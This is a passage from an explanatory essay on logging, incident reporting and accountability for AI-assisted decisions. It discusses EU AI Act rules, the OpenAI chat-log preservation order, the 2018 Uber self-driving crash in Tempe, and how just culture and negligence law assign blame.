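The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the regulation left the Act's general starting date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. It did not postpone Article 73.

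However, the Omnibus also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Together, these provisions seem to leave Article 73 with almost nothing to cover before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, written before the Omnibus, said the reporting rules would apply from August 2026.

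Under the Act's exemption for older systems, a private company that buys a high-risk tool in 2026 might never have to keep its logs if the design stays much the same. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier and a regulator could easily disagree about whether replacing the model behind a tool counts as a significant change.

For machinery, which is handled separately, the Commission has to add requirements for AI safety components to the EU's machinery rules. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on keeping logs and reporting incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Some robots may then be legally required to keep at least part of what an ethical black box would record.

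### Logs of the system, not of its user

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs. They should help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. As Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes, the Act sets no format and no required fields beyond these purposes.

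Remote biometric identification is an exception. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These logs come closest to the minimum record, but an investigator still wouldn't learn from them what the verifiers saw on screen or how many other matches were waiting.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. IAPP says the evidence should name a reviewer and state that person's authority to decide and what should trigger an intervention. Such evidence would help an investigator establish the reviewer's instructions, but not what the reviewer was looking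 at when a bad output arrived.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 for a widespread infringement. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system if this could affect later findings about the cause. That rule protects some evidence, but it applies to the provider. In the example of the storm-damaged fence, the insurance company was the deployer, and one of its employees overwrote the evidence by uploading the missing amendment. To prevent this, an employer would need its own rule that staff save a copy of the document store before correcting it.

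### Six months is a short time

Six months of records may be enough to explain a single decision. The pharmacist's patient had a bleed after four days, and the prisoner's lawyers challenged the first false citations after eight days. But six months is too short to explain gradual drift. Maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines, for example, grew over eleven years.

In the example of the insurance company that loosened its checks on claim forms, the first customer disputed a refusal in about month 26. Logs kept for six months would go back only to month 20, when the new form arrived. The forms that the director used to test the tool's flag before month 18 would already have been deleted, along with the random sample that she abolished.

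Six months is the minimum, and the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. But other laws, especially those on data protection, can set a shorter one. A company could deal with both problems by keeping different material for different periods. It could delete most individual records after about a year, but keep the proposals behind each change in checking and monthly counts of the forms the tool processed and flagged and the errors staff found. This material would take little space, need not identify any customer and would show most of the drift.

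Help Net Security also notes that a regulator may ask a company to prove that nobody has altered its logs. One solution is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's records and store it with an outside body. Any later change to the records would produce a different fingerprint.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Keeping records for safety conflicts with people's wish to delete them. This conflict became sharp in the copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in late 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

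The order covered many people who had nothing to do with the case. Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it included supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers whose agreements meant OpenAI stored nothing.

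OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that logs already saved were an exception. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held some data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open that data.

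Reeves's chat may be among that data. Butler Snow filed its second motion on 12 May 2025, a day before the order. If Reeves used an ordinary consumer account, OpenAI may still hold the chat even if he deleted it. But OpenAI also said it would not give the data to the newspaper, the court or anyone else for the time being, so an investigator may be unable to read a chat even if it was preserved.

The dispute is a good reason not to rely on developers to keep everything. An employer that saves a small record of each work decision does not need anyone's private conversations about their health or family. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting the intrusion further by replacing names with anonymous identifiers and removing sensitive details from incident reports. They also suggest that developers keep full logs for a short initial period and extend it if an investigation requires it. Developers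 could keep logs longer when an agent makes purchases from users' accounts or helps with financial decisions.

Storage is a smaller problem for simple tools. If each record takes 200 kilobytes, mostly for the screen image, a hospital that approves 1,000 orders a day would need about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An agent that reads web pages and runs programs for hours could produce far more data, especially if the developer logs every component, as Ezell and colleagues recommend.

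### Surveillance and defensive behaviour

The entries that reveal most about attention are also the most useful for monitoring staff. A manager could rank pharmacists by how long they keep each output open. If the manager then set a faster target, the record would add to the pressure that an investigator might later need to explain.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives workers limited protection. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but the article does not require their consent or restrict the use of logs in appraisals. Other employment and data protection laws may do so.

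Keeping a record may also change how people behave. A pharmacist who knows the record will show whether she opened the drug reference might open it and close it immediately, leaving investigators with evidence of a check that never took place. Other staff might avoid the record by asking a chatbot on their own phones. But recording could also make people more careful, as personal accountability did in the experiments that Stein cites.

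The usual reply to these objections is to restrict access to the records and use them only for safety. A hospital could give them to its safety team, open a record only after a harmful event or a reported near miss, and bar managers from using it in appraisals. For similar reasons, US law bars the NTSB from disclosing certain safety information that people volunteer if disclosure would discourage others from coming forward. That provision shows that legislators took the fear of disclosure seriously, but it is not evidence that the protection makes people more open.

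An employer with many teams could test whether it helps to promise that only safety investigators will see a team's records. It could make this promise to randomly chosen teams, then add a few outputs it knows are wrong to every team's work. If the promise helps, those teams should report more of their own near misses than the other teams do, and catch at least as many of the wrong outputs.

Even if the promise worked, an employer could not guarantee that a court would never demand the records. OpenAI promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but the court order overrode that promise for more than four months. The special limits in Title 49 cover recordings from cockpits and surface vehicles, so a hospital's records of its pharmacists would need a separate law to get the same protection.

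## Who is accountable if every decision made sense?

A court that demands the hospital's records will want to know who is accountable for the patient's bleed. Suppose the records show that everyone involved had sensible reasons. The pharmacist had a long queue and a tool that, as far as she knew, had never failed her. The manager who bought the tool had read about a successful trial at another hospital. The developer had chosen a plain green line because pharmacists who tested an earlier version complained about clutter. If all three acted reasonably as they saw it, the seriously injured patient has nobody to hold responsible. An organisation could exploit this by dividing a risky decision among so many people that no one's part looks unreasonable.

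The principle might also excuse recklessness. A man who is sure he drives well after six drinks does what makes sense to him when he starts the car. The more careless and overconfident people are, the less reason they see to hold back, so an account from their point of view may excuse them the most.

Both objections depend on treating an explanation as a justification. Separating the two shows that a decision can still be judged after it has been explained, but it doesn't settle who should judge it or by what standard. An organisation that has a sympathetic explanation may never judge the decision at all.

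Another problem with the first objection is that people can be accountable for harm without being at fault. Accountability can mean explaining what happened, compensating the injured, changing how the work is done or accepting punishment, and only punishment clearly requires blame. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

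### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, and with each switch it discarded its record of where she had been. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It did not brake hard after the delay,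 because by then hard braking could only have made the crash less severe, not prevented it. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her video account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

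Her experience may help explain her inattention. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is only a hypothesis, but she may have come to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over, much as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on an alarm.

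The company's decisions had reasons too. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped sending a second person in each car. A new tablet had made it easier to take notes on the system's behaviour, and using one person per car allowed more cars on the road. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) describes this general pattern, in which people trying to meet production targets from their "local perspective" make decisions that together prepare the way for an accident.

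What Vasquez was looking at is less certain. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, and that her own phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. Five years later, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her work phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

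If she was reading work messages, two parts of her job were in conflict, whereas watching a show would have served only a personal goal. The streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not which screen she was watching, and the phone in the console was out of the camera's view. Records from the messaging program might have helped test her lawyers' account.

### Two inquiries into the same facts

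The NTSB does not assign blame. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". All six recommendations went to organisations. Board member Bruce Landsberg asked why anyone would look at a phone so often on such a drive. He pointed to the 73 successful trips and added "Automation complacency!", but the trips explain the behaviour better than the label does.

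Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked Yavapai County to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen". An investigator can work out what an attentive driver would have seen, as the NTSB later did, but what this driver should have seen also depends on how much attention she owed to other people on the road.

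Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only", according to NHPR. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

The same facts can support quite different conclusions in the two inquiries:

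| Fact | What it suggests for preventing another crash | How a prosecutor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez looked down for 34% of the driving time | Uber should monitor operators' attention as they drive | She was not doing her job |
| She had completed the route 73 times | Uber should expect attention to fade after many uneventful trips | She knew the road and her duties |
| Her training covered people crossing outside crosswalks | Uber should have designed the system to expect them too | She knew of this particular danger |
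| Uber taught the phone ban in training but did not have operators sign it | Uber should make the rule more prominent and enforce it | She had still heard the rule |

The two offences also required different states of mind. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, according to FindLaw's *§ 13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification*. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, this means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when the failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Endangerment requires recklessness, as Justia's *§ 13-1201* (2023) shows. A reckless person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it.

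Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to a less serious felony that requires a more blameworthy state of mind. Taken literally, her plea means that she knew she was putting someone in serious danger and carried on. A reconstruction could test that claim about her knowledge and attention. But the plea is weak evidence of her state of mind, because someone facing a homicide charge has good reason to accept a plea bargain whatever she was thinking at the time.

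The outcome greatly affected her punishment. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Any of them might have faced charges if someone had been crossing the road at the wrong moment. A harsher punishment is not evidence that the decision was worse, though there may be good reasons to punish carelessness more severely when it kills someone.

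### Would a peer have done the same?

Many airlines and hospitals try to follow what the psychologist James Reason called a just culture. Staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, but they still answer for recklessness and deliberate harm. To tell these apart, a manager asks whether the person intended harm, was impaired by drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a workable rule. The manager then applies a substitution test, asking whether a peer with the same training and experience would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing this person would be unfair, and a replacement would probably do the same. Dekker uses a similar test to look for explanations, whereas Reason uses it to decide whether blame is appropriate.

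For Vasquez, the answer depends on how the manager describes what she did. Many peers might glance away from an empty road for a few seconds, but fewer would play a television show for the whole trip. We can't tell how common either was from the 18 known offenders, because Uber usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem. Watching 100 randomly chosen trips by other operators would have been much more informative. If 60 of them showed similar phone use, she was behaving normally for the job, but if only two did, she would fail the test.

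But a result of 60 would not reassure anyone crossing the road. When a whole group has drifted into a dangerous habit, every member passes the test. A defender of just culture can reply that the managers who tolerated the habit should answer for it. But those managers also pass if others in their place would have tolerated it. The test can show that singling someone out would be unfair, but not that the group's ordinary conduct was good enough. It is also open to abuse, because the employer usually applies it and may have an interest in the result. If Uber had tested Vasquez's conduct, it would also have been judging its own decision to send her out alone.

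### Who was hurt, and what do they need?

In Dekker's restorative version of just culture, people respond to harm by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs. Herzberg's family might need money, a truthful account of her death and some assurance that no one else would die the same way. The settlement may have met the need for money. Uber later went some way towards providing the assurance by putting a second person back in each car, monitoring operators' gaze as they drove and leaving Volvo's emergency braking on.

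This approach avoids much of the accountability objection because people can owe repair even if their decisions were sensible. In the antibiotic case, the hospital could owe the patient treatment, an explanation and a better display, whether or not anyone was shown to have been careless.

It works less well when the injured person needs someone to acknowledge a wrong. Saying "we are sorry this happened" may not be enough, and saying "we should not have done this" still requires a standard of conduct to judge the action against. A private agreement also does little for other people if a company can afford to settle and continue as before. A truthful account is hard to obtain while prosecution is possible. For the five years until her plea, anything Vasquez told the family could have helped to convict her.

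### Blaming the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a system fails and people blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal commentary by Htin, applies the idea to the Tempe crash. It describes Vasquez as a "liability sponge" who absolved the failures of the automation. She was the only one to face criminal charges, but the NTSB did not absolve Uber, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber paid a settlement.

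Htin attributes her use of the phone to vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice problems during long periods of passive monitoring. But the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the timing does not fit a decline during that trip. Boredom on earlier trips might have led her to expect another dull evening, though that would explain a choice she made in advance rather than a gradual lapse in attention.

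This also shows a limitation of Elish's concept. It describes who tends to get the blame, but deciding whether they deserve it requires a separate judgment about how much control they had. Vasquez could not correct the system's classifications or restore Volvo's braking, but she could have left the show off. The pharmacist fits the concept better. If her hospital required staff to confirm every answer but gave them no time to do so, the rule would rarely catch an error, but whenever the tool failed, someone on staff would have broken the rule.

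Appicharla notes that some researchers, including Reason, object to concentrating on higher-level causes and want investigators to balance them against front-line errors. That seems right for Tempe, where a full account needs to include both Uber's decisions and Vasquez's.

### How negligence differs from local rationality

Negligence law sets an explicit standard, the care a reasonable person would have taken. This standard is used to assign fault, but it is closer to local rationality than that use suggests, and the two differ only at certain steps.

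| Step | Local rationality | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | The person who acted | A reasonable person in the same situation |
| Knowledge gained later | Excluded | Excluded |
| Knowledge at the time | What the person could bring to mind | What a reasonable person would have known or found out |
| Attention | Where it was, and why | Where it should have been |
| Goals | Those the person was pursuing | Relevant if they justify the risk |
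| Result | An explanation | A judgment about whether the care was adequate |

Neither approach lets an investigator or a court fault the pharmacist for not knowing that the tool showed a green line for unrecognised names, if nobody in her position could have known. The approaches differ over the interaction between the two drugs, which she had learned about but did not think of. That lapse helps explain the approval, but a court could hold that a reasonable pharmacist would have remembered the interaction or looked it up, and so find her negligent even if it accepted every detail of the reconstruction.

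American courts often describe reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

This closely resembles the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. The main difference is that P is the probability a reasonable person would have foreseen, whatever the actual person believed. A clerk who sincerely thinks a tool never fails can still be negligent if a reasonable clerk would have known it could fail.

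The formula can also give different results for different people, so someone may be accountable even if the pharmacist's decision was reasonable. Suppose anyone could have found out that her tool is wrong once in 1,000 answers. With the earlier figures, a check prevents $1.60 of harm on average (0.001 × 80% × $2,000) and costs at least $2 of her time, so skipping it is reasonable. But if the hospital uses the tool 1,000 times a day, it can expect about one miss a day, or about $730,000 of harm a year. If a clearer display would prevent half of that harm for $20,000, the hospital is negligent not to make the change. The pharmacist's breach of the March policy would still count against her, but courts generally treat an employer's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the standard.

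In practice, the people who apply the standard know the outcome, and the experiments on hindsight bias suggest they cannot simply ignore it. Htin argues that the danger of hindsight bias is greater with AI, because it is often unclear what an operator could reasonably have done. Courts may then reason that since harm occurred, someone must have failed to take a precaution.

Htin also argues that the burden of checking can become practically infinite. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify its answers by looking. The hospital therefore should not count the doctor's review as a safeguard.

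Htin proposes making the standard clearer by setting duties that companies would have to meet before anything goes wrong. Organisations that use AI would have to design the work around the limits of human attention and train staff on how the tool fails. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have to monitor those systems and report failures to a shared database, and neither could use ignorance of a fault recorded there as a defence.

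The database is the most promising of these ideas because it would change what a reasonable person ought to know. A hospital could no longer claim ignorance of the problem with trade names if three others had already reported it. The presumption is less convincing because a developer could complete every step of a risk-management process and still release the misleading green line. Its paperwork would then be good evidence that it had acted reasonably, which would leave the patient with the same problem the objection raised.

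Courts have found it easier to assign accountability where a profession already has a clear duty. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the court sanctioned Reeves and the two colleagues who had relied on him, but not their firm. It judged all three lawyers by their professional duties rather than their office's usual practice.

### Which judgments a reconstruction can inform

A reconstruction is most directly relevant to what someone was aware of, which often distinguishes recklessness from negligence. Nothing in the record of the pharmacist's evening suggests that she noticed a danger and went ahead anyway. The case against her would be much stronger if a message to a colleague showed that she already suspected the tool was missing trade names.

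It can also show whether a rule was workable, what comparable colleagues did and who could have prevented the harm most easily. These findings often shift attention to people who were not present.

But a reconstruction cannot determine how much care pharmacists owe their patients, whether getting other patients' doses out on time justified the risk, how the hospital and the developer should divide the compensation, or what punishment someone deserves. Two people could agree on everything Vasquez saw, knew and wanted that night and still disagree about whether probation was too lenient.
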